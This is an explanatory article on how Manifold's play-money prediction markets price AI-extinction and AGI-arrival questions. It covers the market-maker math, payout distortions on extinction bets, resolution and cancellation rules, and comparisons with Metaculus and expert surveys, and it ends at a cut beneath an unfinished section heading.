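# Manifold Markets' play-money forecasts of AI extinction and AGI arrival

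## How Manifold turns play-money bets into a probability

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. Since 2022, its users have bet on whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity and on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) will arrive. The site shows the current price of each bet as a percentage chance, and people often quote these percentages as the crowd's view. In June 2026, Accrue's *Markets by James Dillard*, an outside listing of one Manifold user's questions, showed the market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14%, with 814 traders.

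The 14% is a market price, not the result of polling the 814 traders. A small bet on extinction costs about Ṁ0.14 per share, where Ṁ stands for mana, Manifold's play currency. Each share pays Ṁ1 if AI wipes out humanity before the deadline and nothing otherwise. The usual argument for reading such a price as a probability is that anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by trading against it. The strength of that argument depends on details such as how far a single bet moves the price and how long a trader has to wait to get paid.

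### Who trades and who decides

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. The economists Rasooly and Rozzi, who ran a field experiment on the site, write in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) that it has become the world's largest prediction market site by number of markets, but it had only around 10,000 active users at the time of their experiment. Stephen Grugett, Manifold's chief executive, wrote in a March 2025 letter to investors that a significant fraction of active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading firms Bridgewater and Jane Street. Such users may well know more about AI than the public does, but they may also share assumptions that most people don't hold.

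Any user can write a question for a fee in mana, which goes into the market's pool. The same user normally decides the outcome, which Manifold calls resolving the question. Under the April 2026 version of Manifold's FAQ, creators can use their own judgment, which allows questions like "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" They can also resolve to a percentage if the answer is between YES and NO. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances, and they also manage markets whose creators have left. Manifold's guidance for moderators defines an active creator as one who has bet, commented or made a market in the past two weeks.

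Two weeks is short compared with the seven decades that a question about 2100 stays open. People who buy shares in it are betting partly on AI and partly on how someone, quite possibly not the person who wrote the question, will eventually interpret its wording.

### From a bet to a price

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it resolves NO. Each market has an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share and will trade with anyone at any time, so traders can buy shares without finding a person willing to sell.

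Rasooly and Rozzi set out the pricing rule. Say the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, and a trader spends Ṁx on YES. The program first turns the Ṁx into x YES shares and x NO shares. (This is a fair swap, since one share of each kind will together pay exactly Ṁ1 whatever happens.) All of these go into the pool. The program then gives the trader q YES shares, with q chosen so that the product of the two reserves comes back to what it was:

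(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn

Solving for q gives the number of shares that the trader receives:

q = x(n + x + y) / (n + x)

For a very small bet, the x's in the fraction hardly matter, and each mana buys (n + y)/n shares. One share therefore costs n/(n + y), which rises as YES shares in the pool become scarcer. Manifold displays this price as a percentage.

If a pool holds 900 YES shares and 100 NO shares, the price of YES is 100/1,000, or 10%. When a trader bets Ṁ100 on YES, the pool grows to 1,000 YES and 200 NO. To keep the product of the two reserves at 90,000, the program reduces the YES reserve to 450 and gives the trader the other 550 shares. The new price is 200/650, or about 31%. The trader paid an average of Ṁ0.18 per share, well above the Ṁ0.10 shown before the bet, because the price rose during the purchase.

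So a Ṁ100 bet tripled the market's probability, and a new account comes with Ṁ1,000 for free. In a pool ten times as deep, with 9,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, the same bet buys about 918 shares and raises the probability only to about 12%. The mana in the pool is the market's liquidity, and when liquidity is low, the probability may reflect little more than the last trader's belief.

Limit orders can reduce how far a bet moves the price. These are traders' standing offers to buy at a stated price, and Manifold fills a new bet from them before using the pool. If somebody had left an order for Ṁ900 of NO at 10%, it would have filled the whole Ṁ100 bet. The bettor would have received 1,000 YES shares, and the price would not have moved.

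### Why correct a wrong price?

Suppose the price has jumped to 31% and another trader still believes that 10% was right. NO shares now look cheap to this trader. Pushing the price back to 10% takes Ṁ450, which buys 550 NO shares from the pool. If the event doesn't happen, those shares pay Ṁ550, and the profit of Ṁ100 is exactly what the first bettor lost. The second trader believes there is a 90% chance of this, which makes the expected payout Ṁ495 and the expected gain Ṁ45.

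That is the incentive that is supposed to keep prices accurate, although undoing the first bet took four and a half times as much mana as making it. A 10% return is excellent in a market that closes next month, but in one that runs from 2026 to 2100 it comes to about 0.13% a year. The trader could sell earlier, but selling all 550 shares back to the pool returns the Ṁ450 and puts the price at 31% again. To make an early profit, the trader needs other people to push the price lower still.

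*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, makes this complaint about extinction markets in particular. It argues that people who buy YES can't collect if humanity goes extinct, and that even people who want to buy NO can get better annual returns elsewhere on the site. It concludes that the prices "trade more like opinion polls".

Manifold tries to reduce the problem by lending traders mana against their positions. According to its April 2026 FAQ, every user can claim an interest-free loan each day worth 1% to 3% of the value of their positions. Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% interest a day, which compounds to about 11.6% a year. Loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of a trader's equity (the value of the portfolio minus what the trader owes). For non-subscribers, all loans together can't exceed 100% of equity.

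With Ṁ9,000 of equity, the NO buyer above could borrow back the full Ṁ450 over a few months and bet it elsewhere, but only if their other loans leave room under the total cap. In the comments under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the January post that introduced the current scheme, one trader asked about a similar case, a 50-year market. Another replied that borrowing works until the trader reaches the cap. After that, the trader said, mana borrowed against a 50-year bet takes up room that could have been used for quicker ones, so it is better to stick to short-term markets. A third commenter was already at the limit, owing about Ṁ126,000 on a net worth of Ṁ121,000, and couldn't take a return of over 5% on a three-year market. If traders have to pass up 5% over three years, few would probably bet for a return of 0.13% a year.

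In January 2026 Manifold also briefly paid 5% annual interest on open positions, which would have helped patient traders directly. It stopped partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

### What mana is worth

The expected gain of Ṁ45 only motivates people who want mana, and what they can do with it has changed several times.

In the early years, users could donate their mana, Manifold's play money. Manifold sent one dollar to a charity of the user's choice for every Ṁ100, and from January 1, 2024, it capped these donations at $10,000 a month. In explaining the cap, Manifold said it had no legal obligation to keep redeeming mana but acknowledged a "profound informal obligation" to people who had earned it in order to give it away.

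In April 2024 Manifold announced that from May 1 a dollar of donations would cost Ṁ1,000, ten times as much as before. With about a week left, Henri (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged users to give their balances away. Chen replied in the comments that the company had about $1.2 million of mana outstanding and $1.5 million in the bank. It was about to let people win real cash, and it wanted to be able to back every mana and still have money left to operate. Manifold's *Why pivot* said that the site wasn't working as a business. Users had bought about $130,000 of mana in total, while the company was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, most of it from a grant.

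Manifold paid the cash prizes through "sweepstakes" markets. Most American states ban gambling but allow companies to run prize sweepstakes, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explains that a company can use this exception to offer something very like betting for money. Selected questions got a second market on the same page. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, this market shared the question and comments of the mana version but used a separate currency, sweepcash. Users could redeem sweepcash for dollars. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a 2024 critique, reports that donations of ordinary mana to charity had stopped and that only a few prize questions still paid out anything a user could give away.

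Neither arrangement lasted. In a March 2025 letter, Grugett told investors that Manifold had shut sweepstakes down and gone back to play money. He said that fewer people had used them than the company hoped, that they made the site confusing, and that looser federal regulation had removed the advantage they gave Manifold over competitors such as Kalshi, a licensed real-money exchange. According to the April 2026 FAQ, users cannot convert mana to cash. On a page from May 2026, the market "What will be true of Manifold's next Pivot?" gave a 37% chance that the next big change would involve converting mana into donations, and 10% that it would involve cashing mana out. In February 2026, *Manifold spin-off MNX* announced the founders' newer real-money venture, a separate exchange for AI-related assets.

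The purchase price of mana has also changed. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* recalls that it went from 100 per dollar to 1,000 and back to 100. At 100 per dollar, the bet that took the example market from 10% to 31% costs one dollar. The changes also made some users rich by luck. Another user in that thread claimed to have "no prediction skills" and a net worth of Ṁ50,000 from being in the right place at the right time. This luck matters because traders with large balances can move market prices further, and the standard defence of a market is that large balances belong to people who have been right before.

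Without real money at stake, Manifold's traders are motivated mostly by pride. The site publishes leaderboards and profit records, and according to its FAQ, traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progression. That may be enough for many questions. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) argues from an experiment run more than twenty years ago that forecasting markets don't need real stakes. But prestige is also a weaker incentive on long-range questions, because a trader who buys NO on extinction by 2100 will wait a very long time for the leaderboard to reflect it.

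### Cancelled markets

Sometimes neither YES nor NO seems right, because the question turned out to be ambiguous or its premise no longer applies. The market can then resolve N/A, which cancels it. Traders and those who supplied the pool get back the mana they put in.

Cancelling a market also affects traders who have already sold their shares. Suppose someone bought 550 YES shares for Ṁ100 and sold them all for Ṁ250 after the price rose. If the market later resolves N/A, Manifold subtracts the Ṁ150 profit from that person's balance, which can go below zero if they have already spent it. According to *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user essay on Manifold, this "invariably surprises people". Creators used to be able to cancel their own markets, according to Manifold's older help page *Market details*, but the current FAQ reserves that power for moderators and staff.

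The essay gives a good reason for the restriction. Without it, a creator could open a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, bet heavily on YES, and collect if they do. If they don't, the creator could claim the wording was unclear and propose refunding everyone.

Even without cheating, the chance of an N/A resolution can distort a price, because a share wins or loses only if the market isn't cancelled. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and moderators would cancel the market in half of the cases where it doesn't happen. Out of 100 cases, 55 would then resolve YES or NO, and 10 of those would be YES. The fair price of a YES share is therefore 10/55, or 18%, even though everyone agrees that the chance is 10%. The distortion disappears only if cancellation is equally likely whether or not the event happens, which is roughly the principle the essay's writer reaches in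 the comments.

### How Metaculus differs

Metaculus, another forecasting site, combines probabilities that forecasters enter directly into one figure, without any trading, though people often compare its figures with Manifold's as if both came from markets. Once the answer is known, the site scores each forecaster on how close they came. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the Metaculus user lbiii (2024) asked nearly the same question as the Manifold market that stood at 14%. The page lists 76 forecasters and has a "Predict" button, but it shows no shares or trading volume.

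A Metaculus user who believes the chance is 1% can enter 1%. A Manifold trader with the same belief has to bet play money to move the price toward 1%, and how far they move it depends on their balance and patience. But a trader who is very sure can bet more and so influence the price more, while a Metaculus forecaster has no stake to increase.

Metaculus forecasters also face a long wait for their scores. lbiii's question opened three days before its "spot scoring time" of August 14, 2024, when the site takes a forecast for scoring. Metaculus can't score that forecast until the question resolves, which it has scheduled for July 1, 2100.

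## What the extinction markets say and why their payouts distort the price

A user named James Dillard runs the 14% market, one of many on Manifold on nearly the same question with different deadlines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, runs one for 2030, as does another user, Martin Randall.

| Market | Price of YES | Date of price |
|---|---|---|
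| "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" (Dillard) | 14% | June 2026 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Randall) | 5% | early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Yudkowsky) | 13% | early 2025 |
| The same for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 (separate markets) | 12–13% each | early 2025 |

These prices are hard to read together as probabilities. Extinction by 2150 can't be less likely than extinction by 2030, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Yudkowsky's price and the later ones together imply that nearly all the risk falls before 2030. Randall's price implies seven or eight percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2060, and almost none in the 90 years after that. Someone could sincerely hold either view, but the two are incompatible.

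Another pair of prices is even less consistent. Under a Manifold market on extinction from any cause before 2030, a user called jack remarked that its price was lower than that of Randall's market, although AI is only one of the possible causes. jack wasn't surprised, and wrote that the incentives that normally make prediction markets accurate work against accuracy on questions like these.

### Why betting against extinction looks free

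In an ordinary market where a YES share costs q, a NO share costs 1 − q. The buyer of a NO share gains q if the event doesn't happen and loses 1 − q if it does. For a trader who puts the chance of the event at p, the expected gain is

(1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p

so the trader buys NO only when the price looks too high. The sum changes for extinction if four premises hold:

1. The trader cares about mana only while alive.
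2. If AI wipes out humanity, nobody is left to collect.
3. If it doesn't, the trader lives to see the market resolve NO.
4. The trader has no better use for the mana in the meantime.

By the first two premises, losing a NO bet doesn't hurt the trader. The term p(1 − q) therefore drops out, and the expected gain from a NO share becomes (1 − p)q. This is positive whenever the price is above zero and the trader isn't certain of extinction. Somebody who thinks extinction is 90% likely and sees a price of 14% expects to gain Ṁ0.014 on each NO share and lose the same amount on each YES share. Even very worried traders should therefore bet NO until the price reaches zero.

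Real prices are well above zero, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. The second premise has exceptions. jack's market counts only biological humans, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, it would resolve YES and the winners could collect. IhorKendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* also lists a related market titled "If AI wipes out humanity, will it resolve applicable markets correctly?" The third premise is doubtful for distant deadlines, because a 30-year-old who buys NO on Dillard's question in 2026 has to live to about 104 to collect.

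A living trader can also profit from YES shares before the deadline by selling them to someone more worried about extinction. But that buyer can profit only by reselling them too, because the shares can't pay out to a living person.

### What it costs to wait

The fourth premise contributes most to keeping prices high. At 14%, a NO share in Dillard's market costs Ṁ0.86 and pays Ṁ1 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. In early 2025, a NO share in Randall's market at 5% offered about 1% a year. If that market were still at 5% in December 2026, with three years left, the return would be about 1.7% a year.

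Suppose a trader can reliably make 5% a year on other Manifold questions. A promise of Ṁ1 in 2100 is then worth less than Ṁ0.03 today, so this trader wouldn't buy NO on Dillard's question until the price of YES rose above 97%. For a 2030 deadline, the threshold as of December 2026 is about 14%. Manifold's interest-free loans lower these thresholds for traders who can still borrow, but borrowing room is scarce because the loans are capped.

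Traders therefore have a reason to push the price toward zero, but hardly any reason to do it soon. The long wait for the market to resolve also discourages them from buying YES for the final payout, which no one would be alive to enjoy. As a result, patient traders seeking a profit have little reason to correct the price within a very wide range.

People still trade on these questions. Accrue's listing shows about 4.2 million mana of trading on Dillard's extinction question, compared with 197,000 on Dillard's question about the 2026 NBA championship (the listing prints both amounts with dollar signs). The extinction question has 814 traders, three times as many as the NBA question. They are unlikely to be trading for a return of 0.2% a year. Presumably some trade on swings in the price, and others want to put their opinion on record.

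### Polls weighted by mana

A commenter under IhorKendiukhov's post said that many markets of this kind "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". The example was "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", where the leading answer was a slow monopolisation of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. The description fits that market exactly, because no answer can pay a living trader, but it fits Dillard's market less well because NO can pay there.

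Even as a poll, the price would be a peculiar one. Suppose everybody spends a fixed sum on whichever outcome they think likelier, without looking at the price. Manifold creates YES and NO shares in pairs, so if traders deal only with each other, the two sides must end up with equal numbers of shares. If they spend Y mana on YES at an average price of q and N mana on NO at 1 − q, then

Y/q = N/(1 − q), which gives q = Y/(Y + N)

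If traders bet on whichever outcome they think more likely, regardless of the price, then the price is the share of mana bet on YES. A price of 14% could come from a crowd where people holding 14% of the mana feel sure of extinction and everyone else finds the idea absurd. If everyone put the risk at 30%, they would all bet on survival and drive the price to zero. Real traders fall somewhere between this model and the textbook one, since many compare the price with their own estimate before they bet.

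It isn't clear whether the resulting price is too high or too low. The payout rule lowers it, most strongly when the deadline is close enough for NO buyers to expect their money. But YES shares are cheap. At a price of 14%, 100 YES shares cost Ṁ14 and the 100 NO shares that would offset them cost Ṁ86, so one worried person can keep the price up unless others spend about six times as much mana to lower it. People who worry about AI are probably also more likely to seek out these markets.

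The gap between the two 2030 markets shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Yudkowsky's market will never pay either side for being right about extinction, so its traders have less reason to favour NO. The ordinary payout rule could therefore be holding Randall's price eight points too low, but the gap could also arise because people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market. They might be better informed about AI than Randall's traders, or just more pessimistic.

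### Attempts to repair the payout

Yudkowsky's market resolves N/A at the start of 2027, three years before the deadline in the question. Until then, traders' gains and losses count toward their current wealth. Someone who buys 1,000 YES shares for Ṁ130 and sells them for Ṁ200 has an extra Ṁ70 to bet elsewhere, though Manifold takes the Ṁ70 back when the market resolves N/A. If the trader has made 10% on it by then, they keep the Ṁ7. This gives traders some reason to buy YES, since they can profit from a rising price even if extinction never happens.

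The weakness is that these traders are predicting one another's trades. Events before 2027 may not show who was right about 2030, so a trader who expects a wave of alarming news should buy YES even if they think the alarm is mistaken. The reward also shrinks as cancellation approaches, since a trader who took a profit in early December 2026 could use it for less than four weeks. A market that copied the design, on whether humanity would go extinct if superintelligence arrived by 2030, stood at 32% in early 2025.

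Another Manifold user, Isaac King, wrote a question that can pay both sides if humanity survives. The question, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, had 17 traders and stood at 38% on a page from September 2025. In 2100 King will poll philosophers, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), AI professionals and "superintelligences", among others. He will ask them what probability people should have given in 2023 to smarter-than-human AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. If King has died, whoever is then in charge should run the poll as he would have.

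One commenter expected enormous hindsight bias, since everyone answering the poll will know that humanity survived. Randall replied that people estimate the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without that problem. But survival can skew even careful experts' answers. Suppose that in 2023 two theories were equally plausible, one putting the risk at 10% and the other at 70%, so that the right estimate was 40%. Humanity survives in 90% of cases under the first theory and 30% under the second, so the first theory is true in three quarters of the worlds where humanity survives. If experts in 2100 can tell which theory was true and report its figure, their answers will average 25%. Traders who foresee this should price King's market below their real estimate of the risk, and they still have to wait until 2100 for a payout.

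Bryan Caplan, an economist who dismisses the idea of AI extinction, dealt with the problem by paying first, so the pessimist could spend the money before the predicted extinction. Under the terms that Econlib (2017) published, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet, paying Greg Colburn $250 up front for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date if the world hasn't ended.

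If both sides value money now and money in 2030 equally, repaying double is fair when the chance of extinction is 50%. But the bet is also a loan, and for Colburn an expensive one, at about 19% a year or more after inflation. A bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends, so a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no financial reason to take Caplan's offer, however high their p(doom). Caplan thinks sincere pessimists would borrow massively and says they never claim to. Scrooge McDuck argues that heavy borrowing is bad advice even for people who expect powerful AI soon, because they are stuck with the debt if the world survives. A bet between two people also produces no price that updates over time, and Caplan has to trust the other side to pay in 2030.

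Robin Hanson, another economist, has suggested selling tickets to a refuge that could survive a catastrophe. A ticket would be useful to its owner in a catastrophe, when a YES share would be useless, and the owner could sell it at a profit if the danger grew. But its price depends on more than the chance of catastrophe. If p is that chance, s is the chance that the refuge saves its occupants and v is what survival is worth to the buyer, the ticket is worth about p × s × v. An AI capable of killing everyone else might well be able to reach the refuge, which would make s very small. A low ticket price could therefore mean either that people feel safe or that they expect the refuge to fail.

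Scrooge McDuck instead opened markets on smaller AI disasters, which would leave nearly everyone alive to collect. The aim was to trace how the chance falls as the death toll rises. In early 2025, the market on at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 stood at 56% and the one on at least 1,000 deaths at 55%, but the first can't exceed the second if both are probabilities. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. The method also assumes that the chance of extinction can be estimated from the chances of smaller disasters, while some people expect AI to go from minor harm to killing everyone with little in between.

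### How other forecasters answer

Forecasters on Metaculus give much lower figures. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and about 1,700 forecasters put the chance at 1% in November 2025. A month earlier, 76 forecasters on lbiii's question put the chance of AI cutting the population below 5,000 by 2100 at 2%. The two answers are hard to reconcile because, if both are right, AI is at least about as likely to leave a few thousand survivors as to leave none. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters also gave a 7% chance of extinction within five years of the first general AI system, which fits a 1% chance by 2100 only if such a system is unlikely to arrive this century.

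Metaculus avoids part of the incentive problem because forecasters don't tie up any mana, so a 2100 deadline doesn't keep them from making better bets. But they still collect their scores only if humanity survives. Say a site scores a forecast of r at ln(1 − r) when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at p and cares about the score only while alive expects (1 − p)ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0 whatever p is. Someone who only wants points does best by entering the lowest number the site allows and, unlike a Manifold trader, gives up nothing by waiting. So Metaculus still depends on people answering honestly. Many probably do, given that the score is more than seventy years away.

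Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that the usual way to test forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't help when the forecast is human extinction. Some studies have rewarded forecasters in other ways or not at all. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 rewarded participants partly for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Its median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and its median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts on the various risks.

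*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The question covers much more than Dillard's market does, because it had no deadline and disempowerment could leave everyone alive. AlexChalk (2025) notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that another question in the survey, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction, also had a median of about 5%.

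Manifold has a market on that last figure, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. In May 2026, it had 49 traders and gave a 69% chance that the median would be above 5% in the next survey. This market should resolve within a couple of years, when winners on either side can collect, but it forecasts expert opinion, not extinction itself.

Who answers a question can matter more than how they are rewarded. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to people attending a public event at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, much as Manifold's traders choose which markets to enter. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 language models to the 2023 question. Their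 median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed much more closely than human experts do, but they learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

The most recent expert survey asked about a lesser disaster than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which ran in May and June, asked whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. That June, the price on Dillard's market for AI killing everyone was higher, at 14%.

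## What the AGI markets say and what would make them pay

People who bet on AGI can collect if it arrives and humanity survives it, so the AGI markets avoid the worst payout problem of the extinction markets. Their traders have to worry more about what will count as AGI.

About 1,100 people have traded on Manifold's *AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]*, which the site uses for the big countdown clock on its AI page. The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a demanding, adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, judges chat by text with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial one, the judges try their hardest to identify the AI, and the human participants try to help them.

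For detailed rules, the market's description refers traders to a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The Manifold user dreev, who wrote the essay against N/A resolutions, summarises Barnett's rules in the FAQ of Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* Under those rules, the judges have PhD-level expertise in AI, the human participants have PhD-level expertise in a science or engineering field, and each interview lasts at least two hours. The criteria for "AGI When?" are still officially a draft.

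### Why the headline year misleads

Traders in "AGI When?" bet on individual years, and Manifold displays one "expected" year above the prices.

| Copy of the market page | Expected year | Total mana traded |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, before April 2025 | 2032 | Ṁ650,000 |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 2031 | Ṁ970,000 |
| Manifold, May 2025 | 2034 | Ṁ980,000 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | 2036 | Ṁ1.1 million |
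| Manifold, March 2026 | 2038 | Ṁ1.1 million |
| Manifold, stored May 2026 | 2046 | Ṁ1.1 million |

The 2046 figure is probably older than the date its copy was stored. That copy lacks several comments that appear on both March copies, including one that links to an article of February 2, 2026. So the expected year may have reached 2046 before February and then come back down, rather than risen by eight years or more in two months.

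Nobody seems to have documented a cause for the rise. One trader in spring 2025 was betting on later dates because they thought a new advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, still didn't show a use for generative AI. A small amount of trading may have been enough to move the figure. It rose by three years between April and May 2025 on roughly Ṁ10,000 of trading, and as the example pools showed, a single bet can move a thin market a long way.

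The expected year is an average, with each year weighted by its price. In spring 2025 a trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029, got 62%, and asked why the headline year was 2031 when the prices implied that AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2029. Another trader explained that Manifold was showing the weighted average, not the median. If the 62% averaged 2027, the other 38% must have averaged between 2037 and 2038 to bring the headline year to 2031.

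The last option, 2049, raises the average the most. Traders in the comments cite a clarification that the market resolves to 2049 if no AI has qualified by the end of 2048. That option therefore also covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never comes. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2049 adds 0.10 × 21 = 2.1 years to the headline average. The cut-off also hides how late some traders' dates are, since someone who expects AGI in 2150 can only buy 2049.

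Readers can easily mistake this average for a median. Rocket Drew wrote in The Information, a technology news site, probably in December 2025, that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If Drew took that year from the headline, the median could have been several years earlier.

### Will anyone run the test?

A late date can mean that traders expect AI to progress slowly, or that they expect nobody to establish that an AI has passed. The wording only requires an AI that could pass, but somebody has to decide whether one could, and a test would be the obvious way to find out.

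In early 2026 one trader sold their shares because they thought the market was "fundamentally flawed". A YES seemed to require someone willing to organise the test and a leading AI model that would pose as human. The trader expected companies to keep their models from appearing human, and expected this to delay a YES by years however capable the models were. Before April 2025, another trader had similarly objected that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect because its makers would have trained it to be truthful and polite.

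Suppose every trader is certain that AI will be good enough in 2030, but thinks there is a chance c that nobody will establish this before 2049. The expected year is then

2030 + 19c

With c at 42%, the headline date is 2038, even though no trader doubts that AI will be able to pass the test in 2030. The median would still be 2030. Traders who expected slower progress and had no worries about the test could produce the same headline date.

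The Kurzweil–Kapor bet offers one way to get an answer. Kurzweil wins if an AI passes their version of the test by 2029. In April 2025 Manifold's market "Will AI pass the Longbets version of the Turing test", which had the same deadline, stood at 58%, close to the 62% in "AGI When?" at about the same time. (Long Bets is the organisation that hosts the wager.)

When a trader asked when the tests would take place, another answered that none was planned and that the best hope was for one side to concede the bet. A third thought Long Bets was committed to holding a test in 2029 at least, but also thought that no one would train an AI to lie well enough to pass, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose under the literal terms of the bet. Kurzweil might concede for that reason, which would leave "AGI When?" open. Kapor might concede instead if he decided that AIs were clever enough and failed only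 because they were too honest, which would give Manifold a reason to resolve the market without a test.

A commercial model has already passed as human in five-minute conversations. In a study that traders discussed in spring 2025, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. One trader bought Ṁ150 of shares in the nearest date because of this result. Another had tried the test online and wasn't impressed by the participants, since judges who pick the AI more than half the time would do better to guess at random. The study weakens the claim that a model would need special training to pose as a person, but such short conversations are poor evidence of how a model would do in two hours with an expert.

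dreev has suggested a way around the honesty problem. The human participants could pretend to be AIs as well, so that an AI that admitted what it was wouldn't give itself away. A user called Primer replied that nobody would ever run such a test.

### Markets with other definitions

A user called RemNi opened a separate market for almost every year up to 2048, none of which uses a Turing test. Each resolves YES if, before its deadline, someone creates and publicly announces an AI that can handle a wide variety of problems "much like a human being". The description includes learning quickly and from experience.

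Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* stood at 1.1% in November 2025. The later deadlines had these prices in spring 2026:

- Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* was at 3% in May.
- Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% in May.
- Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29% in April.

RemNi has since deleted their account, so nobody is left to say what "learn quickly" means. dreev, who helps moderate the site, asked traders whether these markets should copy the Turing test from "AGI When?". Several objected, including one who had been "dumping money" into the market because they thought a Turing test was a bad criterion.

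On November 2, 2025, a moderator called Stralor tied the series to dreev's market, "In what specific year will we hit AGI?". If dreev's market resolves NO for a given year and every earlier one, so does RemNi's. If dreev's resolves YES, the moderators must still decide whether the AI fits RemNi's description. If traders gave dreev's market a 40% chance of resolving YES in time, and the moderators a 75% chance of then agreeing, the fair price of RemNi's market would be 30%.

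dreev's definition is based on the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The AI has to be the one an employer would choose over a person for remote work, leaving aside legal, ethical and publicity reasons. It also has to win at nearly every level of skill and pay, so that the only reasons left to hire a person are to get a rare superstar at great expense or to save money on someone barely literate.

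In October 2025, shortly before Stralor's decision, only 40 people had traded on dreev's market, for a total of Ṁ7,218, compared with about Ṁ290,000 on RemNi's market for 2026 alone. The description of dreev's market included a warning in capitals not to trade yet because the definition wasn't finished. dreev was also betting on his own market and had bet heavily on NO in RemNi's. He disclosed both and promised to hand over the final decision on his own market if necessary. But traders in RemNi's series now depend on a definition that none of them had agreed to when they bought their shares.

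This may have moved prices. One trader attributed a drop in the 2027 market to fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model, but then noticed that the drop had begun before o3's release. Another suggested that people had realised RemNi was gone and that moderators would be more conservative about resolving YES. If so, part of the drop reflected expectations about how Manifold would resolve the market rather than expectations about AI.

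CalibratedGhosts, an account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that trade on the site, also commented under that market. It argued that 2027 is too early because the three copies can't learn from their mistakes without written notes.

Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* leaves less to a moderator's judgement. It uses a scoring scheme by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives equal weight to ten mental abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%. To count as AGI, a model must score above 95% and be available to outside customers. The scheme's creators, or a third party using comparable methods, must announce the score within six months of the model's release.

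Since each ability is worth 10 points, a model with perfect marks on nine of them still needs more than half marks on the tenth to pass. A model that can't store new long-term memories would score at most 90% and fail.

In December 2025 this market gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving before 2027, 30% before 2029, 44% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. These forecasts are useful alongside a written definition, but they come from just 11 traders.

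Scrooge McDuck's market on Manifold, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, relies on future opinion. Scrooge McDuck promises to hold a poll at the start of each year asking whether the previous year had AGI, and the market resolves to the first year that gets more than half the votes. This avoids arguing over a definition now, but someone has to hold the polls. In early 2025, a trader was already asking for the 2024 poll because the creator was on a break. By April 2026, the market had six traders and Ṁ533 of trading. Its prices for 2026 to 2035 were all between 6% and 10%, about what one would expect if hardly anyone had tried to distinguish between the years.

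### Dates from Metaculus and surveys

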